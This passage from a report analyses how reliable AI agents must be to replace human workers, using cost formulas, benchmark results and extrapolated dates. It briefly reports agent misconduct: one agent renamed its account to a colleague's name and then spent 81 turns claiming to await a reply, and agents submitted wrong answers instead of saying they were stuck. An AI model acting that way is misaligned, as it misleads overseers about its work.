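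These dates are also conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. One of the three forecasters lowered this to 60% to allow for unknown problems. The same forecaster suggested that AI systems' poor judgment and alignment, which already reduce uplift, could become the bottleneck.

FutureSearch charts how several prominent forecasters have changed their dates, using one end point for all of them: "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". It admits that this definition is a stretch for some of them. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%, and the 2018 poll suggests that a difference like that can shift forecasts by decades.

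Some forecasters doubt that automation requires ever-longer horizons. Cotra argues that projects lasting months are mostly collections of shorter tasks, so AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, although she does not expect this to work completely. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

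That argument requires agents to succeed "consistently," which is demanding. If a project consists of 25 such tasks and agents succeed at each 80% of the time, they get all 25 right on the first try in about one project out of 260. If failures are random and reliably detected, agents can retry and need about 31 attempts in total, only six more than if every attempt succeeded. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but Cotra counts only four that it solved reliably.

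## How reliable AI must be before it can replace a person

Testers report results at success rates of 50% or 80% because those rates are practical to measure. The rate an employer needs before replacing a person depends on what a mistake costs and whether anyone would catch it in time. The employer can calculate this rate for each task by comparing costs. It is often well above 80%, but a good enough check on the work can lower it to 60% or less.

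### What an undetected error costs

Suppose a person does a task for a labour cost of $H$ and makes an error that nobody catches a fraction $e$ of the time. Each such error costs $L$, so the person's work costs $H + eL$ on average. An AI system does the same task for $A$ and leaves an uncaught error a fraction $q$ of the time, at an average cost of $A + qL$. If $w = H - A$ is the saving per task, the AI is cheaper when

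$$A + qL < H + eL \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q < e + \frac{w}{L}.$$

Suppose using AI instead of a person saves $50 per task, each error costs $50,000, and the person makes errors on 1% of tasks. Unchecked AI then saves money only if its error rate is below 1.1%, which means a success rate above 98.9%. The person's own error rate accounts for 1 percentage point of that limit, and the $50 saving adds only 0.1, or one extra error per thousand tasks.

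With the same saving and the same human error rate, the requirement depends on the stakes as follows:

| Cost of an undetected error | Highest error rate at which unchecked AI pays | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 51% | 49% |
| $500 | 11% | 89% |
| $5,000 | 2% | 98% |
| $50,000 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| $5 million | 1.001% | 99.0% |

METR's remark that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more matches the middle row, where an error costs 100 times the saving. METR gives this as a judgement, without a calculation, and applies it only to work that is both "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable", which in the formula means a large $L$ and errors that go undetected. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. With the numbers above,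 unchecked AI at 90% pays only if an error costs less than about $556, or eleven times the saving.

When stakes are high, how reliable the AI must be depends almost entirely on the person's error rate, $e$, which few employers know. If the person in the $50,000 example errs 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, the highest error rate the AI can have falls from 1.1% to 0.6%. The AI's error rate is no easier to establish. By the rule for failure-free trials given earlier, showing that it is below 1.1% takes about 270 successes in a row.

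### What a check is worth

Now suppose that someone, or some program, checks every AI output at a cost of $k$ and catches a fraction $d$ of the errors. A person redoes each task on which the check finds an error, at the usual cost of $H + eL$. The errors that the check misses still cost $L$ each. AI with checking is then cheaper than the person when

$$q < \frac{w - k + eL}{d\,(H + eL) + (1-d)\,L}.$$

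If the check catches every error and people never make mistakes, this reduces to the earlier time-saving rule. The success rate then only has to exceed the cost of running and checking the AI divided by the usual cost of the task.

Suppose the check costs $10 and the AI costs almost nothing to run, so $H$ is about $50. An undetected error still costs $50,000, and people still err 1% of the time. The middle column below compares checked AI with a person whose work nobody checks. This favors the AI, because the firm could have bought the same check for its staff. The last column compares checked AI with a person whose work gets the same $10 check.

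| Share of errors the check catches | Required success rate, person unchecked | Required success rate, person checked too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 98.0% |
| 95% | 82.1% | 97.1% |
| 99% | 48.3% | 90.1% |
| 99.9% | 9.9% | 54.0% |

An AI that succeeds 60% of the time can be reliable enough to replace a person even when an error costs $50,000, but only if a check catches about 98.4% of its errors, or nearly 99.9% if the person's work would also be checked. Some checks are that good, such as a bank reconciliation that must balance to the cent, but a manager skimming a report would surely miss more errors than that.

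Lower stakes make this much easier. If an error costs $500, a $10 check that catches nine errors in ten lowers the required success rate from 89% to 55%. But if the check costs $45, because an expert has to read the whole output, the required rate goes back up to about 90% and the firm gains nothing from checking. This is why, at the same success rate, AI can take over far more work whose results are quick to test than work whose results take an expert an afternoon to judge.

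The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the checker rejects a good output and someone redoes it unnecessarily. It also treats $k$ and $d$ as fixed, though both probably get worse as AI improves. METR's note on the limits of time horizons warns that a system needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. The remaining errors are also likely to be the ones reviewers find hardest to spot.

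### Steps that exist to catch errors

EY rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks on how AI would affect checks against errors, and found that AI could remove steps without raising the risk of errors in fewer than 3% of them. The tasks span 923 occupations, which account for 96.7% of US employment. Gaál reports that EY judged that firms might need to strengthen existing safeguards for 27% of tasks, weighted by employment. Some of these tasks might also need new checkpoints or a redesigned workflow.

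The 3% comes from a consultancy's rating of which steps a firm can drop, and does not estimate how many tasks AI can do. Drafting a contract could fail EY's criteria even if AI drafted every contract well, because the lawyer's review is a step worth keeping. In the formula's terms, EY looked for steps a firm can drop without lowering $d$, the share of errors caught, and found few.

*Az AI gyorsíthatja a vállalati működést, de a kontroll nélküli automatizálás kockázatos* (2026), an article in the Hungarian trade magazine Store Insider, reports EY's further reasoning that a redundant round of administration may be safe to cut, but an expert's approval adds value even if it is slow. EY partner Mihály Zala argues that the faster and more independently AI systems work, the more a firm needs points where someone can stop a wrong figure or assumption before it spreads to connected systems.

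That argument is sensible, but the 3% is weak evidence for it. O\*NET's short descriptions don't list the steps a particular firm follows, so EY's raters probably had to infer many of them. Neither press account gives an error rate for people or for AI. EY also sells advice on redesigning workflows, so it has a commercial interest in finding that most workflows need redesigning.

### Twenty steps in a row

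A standard calculation supports Zala's worry about errors that spread. If a job consists of $n$ steps, each step must be right, and the steps succeed independently with probability $s$, the job succeeds with probability $s^n$. A 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. To keep the error rate of a 20-step job below the 1.1% in the first example, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.94% of the time.

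*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to working time, assuming a constant chance of failure for each hour the work would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The essay treats this constant rate as a baseline, since a failure rate that rises or falls over a run would be a clue to what agents do wrong or right.

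Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that each of 20 steps fails 5% of the time. If the failures always fall in the same few runs, the job succeeds 95% of the time, and if they always fall in different runs, it never succeeds. The 36% lies between those extremes. The exact expression is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{step } i \text{ is right} \mid \text{all earlier steps were right}),$$

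so the question is how likely an agent is to go wrong when nothing has gone wrong yet. An agent that has handled 15 steps correctly has shown that it understands the job, and its chance on the sixteenth is probably better than its average.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange requests and data. Their benchmark has 241 single tasks, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading, and 226 chains of up to 20 such tasks in the same simulated system. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 35% of the 20-task chains. It passed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding groups of chains that seemed faulty, the predicted success rate on 20-task chains was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. The formula would give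 that actual rate if each step succeeded independently 98.5% of the time.

Part of that gap comes from the grading. The grading program checks only the last task in a chain and the earlier tasks it depends on, so agents could skip some of the work. Successful runs on chains of 20 tasks typically made just 14 calls. The rest probably reflects correlated success, since a model that copes with the early part of a simulated system tends to cope with the later part. Wan and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but their data do rule out simply multiplying success rates for tasks and grading of this kind.

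Other tests point the opposite way. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. In software engineering, the average share of each task that the models completed fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest. In document processing it fell only from 74% to 71%. This fits the MIT study's suggestion that its curve was much flatter than METR's because programming has long chains of dependent steps and much paperwork doesn't.

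Khanal and colleagues also found that up to 19% of runs collapsed into disorganised behaviour, such as calling the same tools over and over or contradicting earlier observations. This happened most often with the strongest models, which attempted more ambitious strategies. The researchers expected long tasks to fail more often than they would if errors were independent, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if a single mistake already ruins the job, staying confused afterwards doesn't change the success rate. In that case, chains do worse than the formula predicts only if an agent becomes more likely to make its *first* mistake as the run goes on, for instance because its working memory fills up.

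### Whether agents catch their own mistakes

Independence also fails if agents notice errors and repair them. If an agent errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps and repairs a fraction $c$ of those errors, its effective success rate per step is $1 - \varepsilon(1-c)$. An agent that errs on 5% of steps has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps if it repairs none of its errors, 60% if it repairs half, and 82% if it repairs four in five. The last figure is the same as for an agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none.

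Evidence from real runs suggests that agents often miss the chance to correct their errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to their origins. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the mistake.

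In one reported run, an agent had to use a simulated company's chat system to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures can't give a value for $c$ because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, which leaves out any run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. The annotations also came from an AI model, although a partial comparison with human labels on 88 of the runs gives some reassurance. The study does show that agents often had the information they needed but overlooked it. In the researchers' assessment, an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught many of the errors.

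*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that models that correct themselves without an outside check don't reliably become more accurate and can become less accurate. In one comparison it cites, the strongest of three models was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the weakest was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8%. If the strongest model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, self-correction would raise its accuracy from 94% to 95%. The comparison includes GPT-3.5, from 2022, and current models may well do better. But a firm shouldn't assume a high $c$ without measuring it, and an outside check, such as a test that the code must pass, is a safer source of corrections.

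### How consistent agents are over repeated runs

Wan and colleagues ran every task five times with each of their 19 models. Across the models, the share of tasks passed at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The models would be nearly interchangeable for a firm that can discard failed attempts without harm, but not for one whose agents send payments or change customer records.

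The best models' success rates fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to pass all five attempts at a task instead of one. If a model that passes 88% of single attempts failed at random, it would pass all five only 53% of the time. The best models' failures must therefore fall mostly on the same tasks, as the patchy system's did. The success rate of GPT-5.4-mini, a small and cheap model, fell by 26.3 points.

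Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general research questions. The models' overall reliability score improved only slightly over those 24 months, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research questions. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

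Rabanser and colleagues found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones, which seems to contradict Postman's results, but the two studies define consistency differently. Rabanser and colleagues' measure gives a perfect score on a task the model always fails, so a weak model that fails reliably scores well. Postman's counts only tasks on which the model always succeeds, which is closer to what an employer needs to know. Still, a strong model's low score on the first measure means that a firm can't predict which attempts will work.

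Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, to test whether the ratings could identify wrong answers. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate than older models' was. On the research questions, though, the ratings had not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and some of the newest models' ratings were worse. Confidence that is accurate only on average doesn't help a reviewer choose which outputs to read.

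### Standards in aviation, industrial safety and driving

Some industries have long had limits on how often a machine may fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note in their survey of safety-critical engineering. SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, sets the dangerous failure probability for equipment that acts only on demand at between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as below one in 100,000.

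The natural benchmark for a driverless car is a human driver. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on US roads, and people drive nearly all of those miles. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is about one death per three million hours, roughly 300 times the FAA's target rate for aircraft systems. By the same rule for failure-free trials, a driverless fleet would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death before a tester could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers.

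These numbers count only the worst failures, and they are rates per hour, per demand or per mile, so they can't be converted directly into success rates on office tasks. An agent that formats a refund letter badly has failed its task but has not caused a catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would have an excellent average score.

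Regulators can also require a higher success rate than the cost formula gives. Suppose that automating a cockpit function saved $1,000 per flight hour and that a crash cost the airline $1 billion. The formula would then allow one extra crash per million flight hours, a thousand times the FAA's target. The airline's costs don't include all the harm from a crash, and passengers have no say in the trade-off. For work that puts third parties at risk, the formula gives the lowest success rate at which an employer would gain, but the acceptable rate may be far higher.

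Nobody can test an aircraft system for the three billion hours that the same rule would require, so engineers rely partly on redundancy. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one AI model would give less protection because they would tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Whether the human error rate is the right bar

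The cost formula supports the objection that people fail too, because the error rate it allows, $e + w/L$, never falls below the human error rate $e$, however high the stakes. If experienced staff get 5% of a task wrong and an AI system gets 4% wrong, a firm that rejects the system because it isn't perfect will make more errors and pay more. The argument is stronger for driving, where waiting for a perfect system could lead to more deaths.

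But the formula compares the two error rates as if AI and human errors were interchangeable, and there are reasons to doubt that.

An AI system with the same error rate as the people it replaces may cause larger losses, because its errors can be correlated. If an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and its clerks get 1% of them wrong, their 1,000 errors are scattered across many kinds of claim. An AI system with the same error rate might make all 1,000 by misreading one clause in the same way. The expected loss would be the same if every error cost the same amount, but correlated errors probably cost more. A thousand customers with an identical complaint can bring a lawsuit, and a mistake repeated that often may breach a regulator's limit before anyone checks. However, the insurer can fix a systematic error permanently, whereas it has to retrain clerks one by one and then train their replacements.

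Correlated errors do more damage when a second model is used as a cheap check on the first. Suppose the reviewer would catch 90% of random errors but shares the first model's blind spots on half of all errors. It then catches only 45%. If a check costs $10 and an error costs $50,000, as before, and the comparison is an unchecked person, the required success rate rises from 90% to 98%. In the Postman benchmark, all 19 models failed 18 of the 226 chains on all five attempts. Wan and colleagues leave the cause open because the instructions for those chains did not mention some of the steps that the grader checked. Even if the instructions were at fault, the example is relevant because vague instructions are common at work, and a person might have asked a question where every model went wrong.

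AI errors may also be harder to spot than human ones. A person who is lost usually shows it by asking for help or missing the deadline, and colleagues have learned to watch for those signs. In the Postman tests, agents could stop and report that they were stuck, but on the sound chains of 20 tasks they did so in only 7 of 219 failures. In the other 212, they submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

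The formula can allow for this. Suppose a person errs 1% of the time, and colleagues further down the line catch 80% of those errors before they do harm. If they also catch 80% of the AI's errors, the AI can err 1.5% of the time in the $50,000 example. If they catch only half, the limit falls to 0.6%, below the person's 1%. How often colleagues miss AI errors, compared with human ones, therefore matters as much to an employer as the error rate itself.

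Liability also affects how reliable the AI must be. If a professional's insurance covers 80% of the cost of a mistake, a $50,000 mistake costs the firm only $10,000. If no policy clearly covers the AI, the firm may bear the whole loss, and unchecked AI must then err less than 0.3% of the time to be worth using. A tribunal in British Columbia held in 2024 that a company remains liable for what its chatbot tells customers, so a firm can't count on blaming the software. Because insurance only moves the cost to someone else, the error limit for society as a whole is still 1.1%. Clearer liability rules or better insurance could bring the firm's incentive back into line with that limit.

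These objections justify setting the AI's maximum error rate below the human rate by an amount that depends on the task, and occasionally above it, where AI errors are easier to catch than human ones. They do not justify requiring perfection. Even the simple rule that the AI should make errors no more often than a person can be hard for an employer to apply, because the two rates can be very close. With the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and 80% power), telling an AI error rate of 1.1% from a human rate of 1.0% would take about 160,000 graded tasks from each.

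## How the estimates change when the required success rate rises

Work that nobody checks often needs a success rate near 99%, but published measurements mostly stop at 50% or 80%. Two of the studies, MIT's on workers' grades and METR's on time horizons, include fitted trends that can be extended to higher rates. The dates, delays and upper limits in the tables below are all calculated from published inputs and do not appear in the studies. The dates assume that current trends continue unchanged.

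### Dates for office tasks

Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. On a logistic curve, steady progress adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, every year. Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters is a gain of 0.35 a year. Those percentages are rounded, though, and the yearly gain that the researchers estimated from all the grades is 0.411, with a standard error of 0.020. Their curve for the best models is

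$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.438 - 0.308\,\log_{10}T + 0.411\,R,$$

where $T$ is the task's length in minutes and $R$ is the model's release date in years since the start of 2023. With $T$ at 90 minutes, the curve gives 60% for mid-2024 and 71% for August 2025, which matches the reported rates. Solving for $R$ gives the date for any other rate.

| Success rate on 1.5-hour tasks | Calculated date, logistic curve | Calculated date, alternative curve |
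|---|---|---|
| 80% | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 90% | Late 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 95% | Mid-2030 | Early 2031 |
| 99% | Mid-2034 | Early 2036 |
| 99.9% | Early 2040 | Late 2042 |

The last column uses the researchers' other functional form, in which fatal errors occur at random as the work goes on, with the curve passing through the same two success rates. The rounded gain of 0.35 a year happens to give almost the same dates.

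Near the top of the curve, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 5.6 years ($\ln 10 / 0.411$), so going from 99% to 99.9% takes nearly as long as going from 90% to 99%. Task length and job family matter much less. A task ten times as long reaches any given rate only nine months later. In the July data, legal work had the lowest average success rate of any large job family, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%. If both improve at the general pace, legal work would reach any given rate about two years later.

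Mertens and colleagues also write that AI could reach "near-perfect success rates at average-worker quality by 2035". They do not say what rate counts as near-perfect. On the curve above, which uses their lowest quality bar, 1.5-hour tasks would have a success rate of about 99.2% at the start of 2035, or one failure in 120 attempts. A firm that could accept only one failure in 1,000 attempts would have to wait another five years.

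The quality of the grading also affects the estimated dates. The researchers kept graders who had failed one of the four attention checks, and those graders recorded slower progress than the ones who had passed all four (0.336 a year against 0.414, for all 41 models). If each trend continues, success rates reach 99% in 2037 based on the first group's grades and in late 2034 based on the second's.

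One of these dates, about October 2026, has already passed. If the trend held, the best models had reached an 80% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks by then. The study's data can't confirm this because its newest models date from August 2025.

### Delays for software tasks

METR's trend gives a simple rule for how much longer a stricter rate takes. If the 50% horizon $h_{50}$ doubles every $d$ months, and the horizon $h_p$ at a higher success rate $p$ stays a fixed fraction of it, then AI reaches any task length at the higher rate later by

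$$\text{delay} = d\,\log_2\frac{h_{50}}{h_p} = \frac{d}{\beta \ln 2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope of METR's success curve. The second delay column below uses the horizons that METR got for Claude Opus 4.6 after correcting for noise in the human times (7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%), which imply a steeper slope than the published fit. The last column starts from the model's published horizons in February 2026 and gives the date at which the best models would reach each rate on software tasks of 1.5 hours. All three columns assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

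| Success rate | Calculated delay after 50%, published fit | Calculated delay, noise corrected | Calculated date for 1.5-hour software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 months | 9 months | Spring 2026 |
| 90% | 19 months | 15 months | Autumn 2026 |
| 95% | 25 months | 20 months | Spring 2027 |
| 99% | 40 months | 31 months | Mid-2028 |
| 99.9% | 60 months | 46 months | Early 2030 |

The starting point fits later reports reasonably well. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to September 2026 gives a 50% horizon of about 46 hours, close to the work week that reporters gave for GPT-6 Astra.

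If a horizon is wrong by a factor of two, these dates shift by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months. The confidence interval that Cotra gives for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 13 months of progress. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress.

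An error in the doubling time would matter more, because every delay is proportional to it. With METR's older doubling time of seven months, the 99% delay is more than six years. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time. Also, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

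### Why the two sets of dates disagree

The two trends give dates for 80% that are about six months apart on tasks of the same length, but their dates for 99% are six years apart and those for 99.9% are ten. The yearly gain in log-odds on tasks of a fixed length explains the pattern. It equals the slope times the growth rate of the horizon:

$$g = \beta \times \ln 2 \times \frac{12}{d}.$$

METR's software tasks have a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives a gain of 1.39 a year. The MIT office tasks have a slope of 0.134 on METR's scale and a doubling time of 2.7 months, which gives 0.41, matching the researchers' estimate. The office horizon doubles faster, but its curve is so flat that each doubling raises the success rate only slightly.

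Some of the difference may come from timing, since the MIT trend ends in August 2025 and METR's 3.6-month doubling time describes 2026. If software horizons were still doubling every seven months during the MIT study, their yearly gain was about 0.71, and the speed-up since then accounts for roughly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. But Newsroom America describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months. If that was the pace during the MIT study, nearly all of the gap comes from the slope, which would reflect the kind of work or how the MIT researchers graded it.

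No one has tested either trend against ordinary company work at these success rates, and the software trend probably overstates how well agents do that work. In October 2026, agents finished 46% of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour requests without help, while METR's curve, extended to that month, predicts about 86%.

Both calculations also extrapolate far beyond their data. On the MIT curve, the newest models had a success rate of only about 78% on six-minute tasks, and about 99% of the tasks in the sample took longer than that. The METR tasks that AI almost always passes are very short, and a few odd failures on them can distort the curve. METR's single slope also averages steeper parts of the curve with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If the curve is steeper for long tasks, the delays are shorter than the table shows.

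When the required success rate is 99.9%, the shape of the curve can determine whether there is any date by which systems will meet it. METR's alternative curve caps success at 99.5%, so on that curve no system ever reaches 99.9%. METR based the cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. If that research is right, people can't reach 99.9% without checks either, and firms that meet the requirement presumably check the work.

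### What the headline shares become

For task shares, a stricter threshold can't give a new figure unless the study measured success. Where it did, the average sets an upper limit. If a share $S$ of tasks each have a success rate of at least $\tau$, those tasks alone contribute at least $S\tau$ to the average success rate $P$. Therefore

$$S \le \frac{P}{\tau}.$$

The percentages in the table's last two columns are these upper limits, except in the last two rows, which give measured or fitted results. "Unknown" marks cells that the published data can't fill. For CoworkerBench, the limit at 99% comes instead from the 50% of tasks that the agent passed in all three attempts, since an agent with a 99% success rate on a task would pass all three 97% of the time.

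| Estimate | Headline | Success rate behind it | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US jobs at high risk | None stated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 15% of tasks exposed to a chatbot alone | None stated; about 60% if running and checking take a tenth of the usual time | Unknown | Unknown |
| McKinsey | 57% of US work hours | None stated; could be as low as 50% against a median worker's standard | Unknown | Unknown |
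| Global Automation Atlas | 41.4% of task ratings | "Sufficient" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | None stated for language models | Unknown | Unknown |
| EY | Under 3% of tasks | No added risk of errors | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Impacts survey | Every task by 2047 (50% chance) | Better than people on each task | Unknown | Unknown |
| MIT worker grades | 60% of answers acceptable | An average | 75% | 61% |
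| GDPval, GPT-5 | 39% of comparisons won or tied | An average | 49% | 39% |
| CoworkerBench, best agent | 68.2% of runs passed | An average | 85% | 52% |
| Agents' Last Exam, best agent | 24.0% of tasks passed | An average | 30% | 24% |
| Remote Labor Index, June 2026 | 4.17% of projects completed | An average | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's agents, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% done without help | An average | 58% | 46% |
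| Epoch Automation Reports, October 2026 | 65% of rubric items met | An average over rubric items | 0 of 11 tasks passed | 0 of 11 tasks passed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12-hour horizon | 50% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 20 seconds |

Nearly all the studies with the widest coverage of the economy are in the rows marked unknown. Those rows contain the estimates that governments and forecasters quote most, and we cannot calculate how much of the 47% or the 57% would remain at a 99% success rate.

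The upper limits are generous, because they assume that AI almost always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. A figure near zero fits the MIT data equally well, and the earlier estimate from task length alone was also near zero. The upper limit for the Remote Labor Index is so low that the range below it hardly matters.

### Conclusions that hold at a higher bar

The finding that AI is improving quickly still holds when the required success rate rises. If the slope of the logistic curve stays constant, the horizon doubles equally fast at every success rate. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope was changing over time, and the estimated change (0.027 a year, with a standard error of 0.031) was too small to distinguish from zero. METR expects the same trend at higher rates on its own tasks. This assumption is reasonable and has some support at lower rates, but neither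 group has measured the trend at 99%, and it could still flatten at very high success rates.

When the required success rate rises, AI also remains useful to people who stay involved in the work, because that usefulness doesn't depend on reaching a threshold. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but the gain didn't require either model to be right 99% of the time.

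The simple time-saving model from earlier leads to the same conclusion. If running an AI and checking its work takes a tenth of the time the task usually takes, the firm saves 61% of that time at a success rate of 71% and 89% at 99%, so more than two-thirds of the eventual benefit is available now.

AI needs a higher success rate when nobody checks its work. In the earlier example, where an error costs $50,000 and a person errs 1% of the time, unchecked AI needs to succeed 98.9% of the time. On the MIT trend, AI reaches that rate on 1.5-hour tasks in 2034. A $10 check that catches nine errors in ten lowers the required rate to about 90%, which AI reaches on the same trend in late 2028.

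Estimates of when AI will replace whole jobs are the least certain. AI can automate a job only when it is reliable enough at the task it does worst, unless the employer can split that task off. On the MIT trend, AI reaches 99% success on a typical 1.5-hour task more than two years before it does so on a 1.5-hour task where it now succeeds half the time. We can't tell from the MIT data which tasks lag like this or how many a given job contains. METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

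### Whether reliability could rise abruptly

The trends above could be too pessimistic if better checking, retries or new training methods raise the success rate beyond what gradual improvement would. There is 2026 evidence on each.

Checking has the largest potential effect. If a check catches a share $d$ of bad outputs and passes all the good ones, the odds that an accepted output is right become

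$$\frac{p}{(1-p)(1-d)},$$

so the check multiplies the odds by $1/(1-d)$. Catching nine errors in ten adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as 5.6 years of progress on the MIT trend or 20 months on METR's. A system that succeeds 71% of the time would have a success rate of 96% among accepted outputs, and about a quarter of the tasks would go back to a person. A firm that found such a check could get that improvement in a single step.

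However, cheap checks of that quality exist mainly where a program can tell right from wrong. Even there, METR also uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious passes for people to review. Where success is a matter of judgement, another model may be an unreliable checker, since AI graded philosophical arguments worse than people did in METR's November tests. A second model that shares half of the first one's blind spots, as in the earlier example, catches only 45% of errors, which is equivalent to about 17 months on the MIT trend instead of 5.6 years.

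Retries also depend on a check, since someone or something must recognise the successful attempt. They help only when failures are random. If every CoworkerBench task had the same chance of success, the best agent would pass 99% of tasks at least once within five attempts. With a smooth spread of task difficulty (a beta distribution) that matches the published results, it would pass about 94% within ten attempts and need about a hundred to reach 99%. In Postman's tests, no model passed more than 92.3% of tasks, even with five attempts at each.

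*ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on real AI research, where a program can measure whether a new method beats an existing baseline. Its agent beat the baseline on the main part of the task in 1 of 15 full runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. If each run had an independent one-in-15 chance of success, 67 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success, which the program would identify. But one success in 15 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from a dozen to more than two thousand. Retrying also won't help with any problems the agent can't solve at all.

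Rabanser and colleagues give some reason to expect random variation between attempts, which could let a retry succeed where the first attempt failed. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, which makes the cost of retrying hard to predict.

New training methods have probably raised success rates the most so far. Newsroom America attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training when its answers are right. This works best where a program can check the answer and is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. On software, the yearly gain in log-odds of success has roughly doubled from the 0.71 implied by METR's older trend. If progress on office tasks sped up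 by the same factor after August 2025, the projected date for 99% success on 1.5-hour tasks would move from 2034 to early 2030, and the date for 99.9% from 2040 to 2033.

The MIT data show no such jump up to that point. Larger models did only modestly better. On tasks of 1.5 hours, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) were ahead of smaller ones by 0.36 in log-odds, less than one year's gain on the general trend, and their lead shrank on longer tasks. Going from the 71% success rate of August 2025 to 99% takes a gain ten times as large as that lead. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training to combine the parts of long tasks, possibly by reinforcement learning. Rabanser and colleagues also suspect that dependable agents will require work aimed at reliability itself. They found that models trained to reason step by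 step were generally more reliable than others, but that their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.
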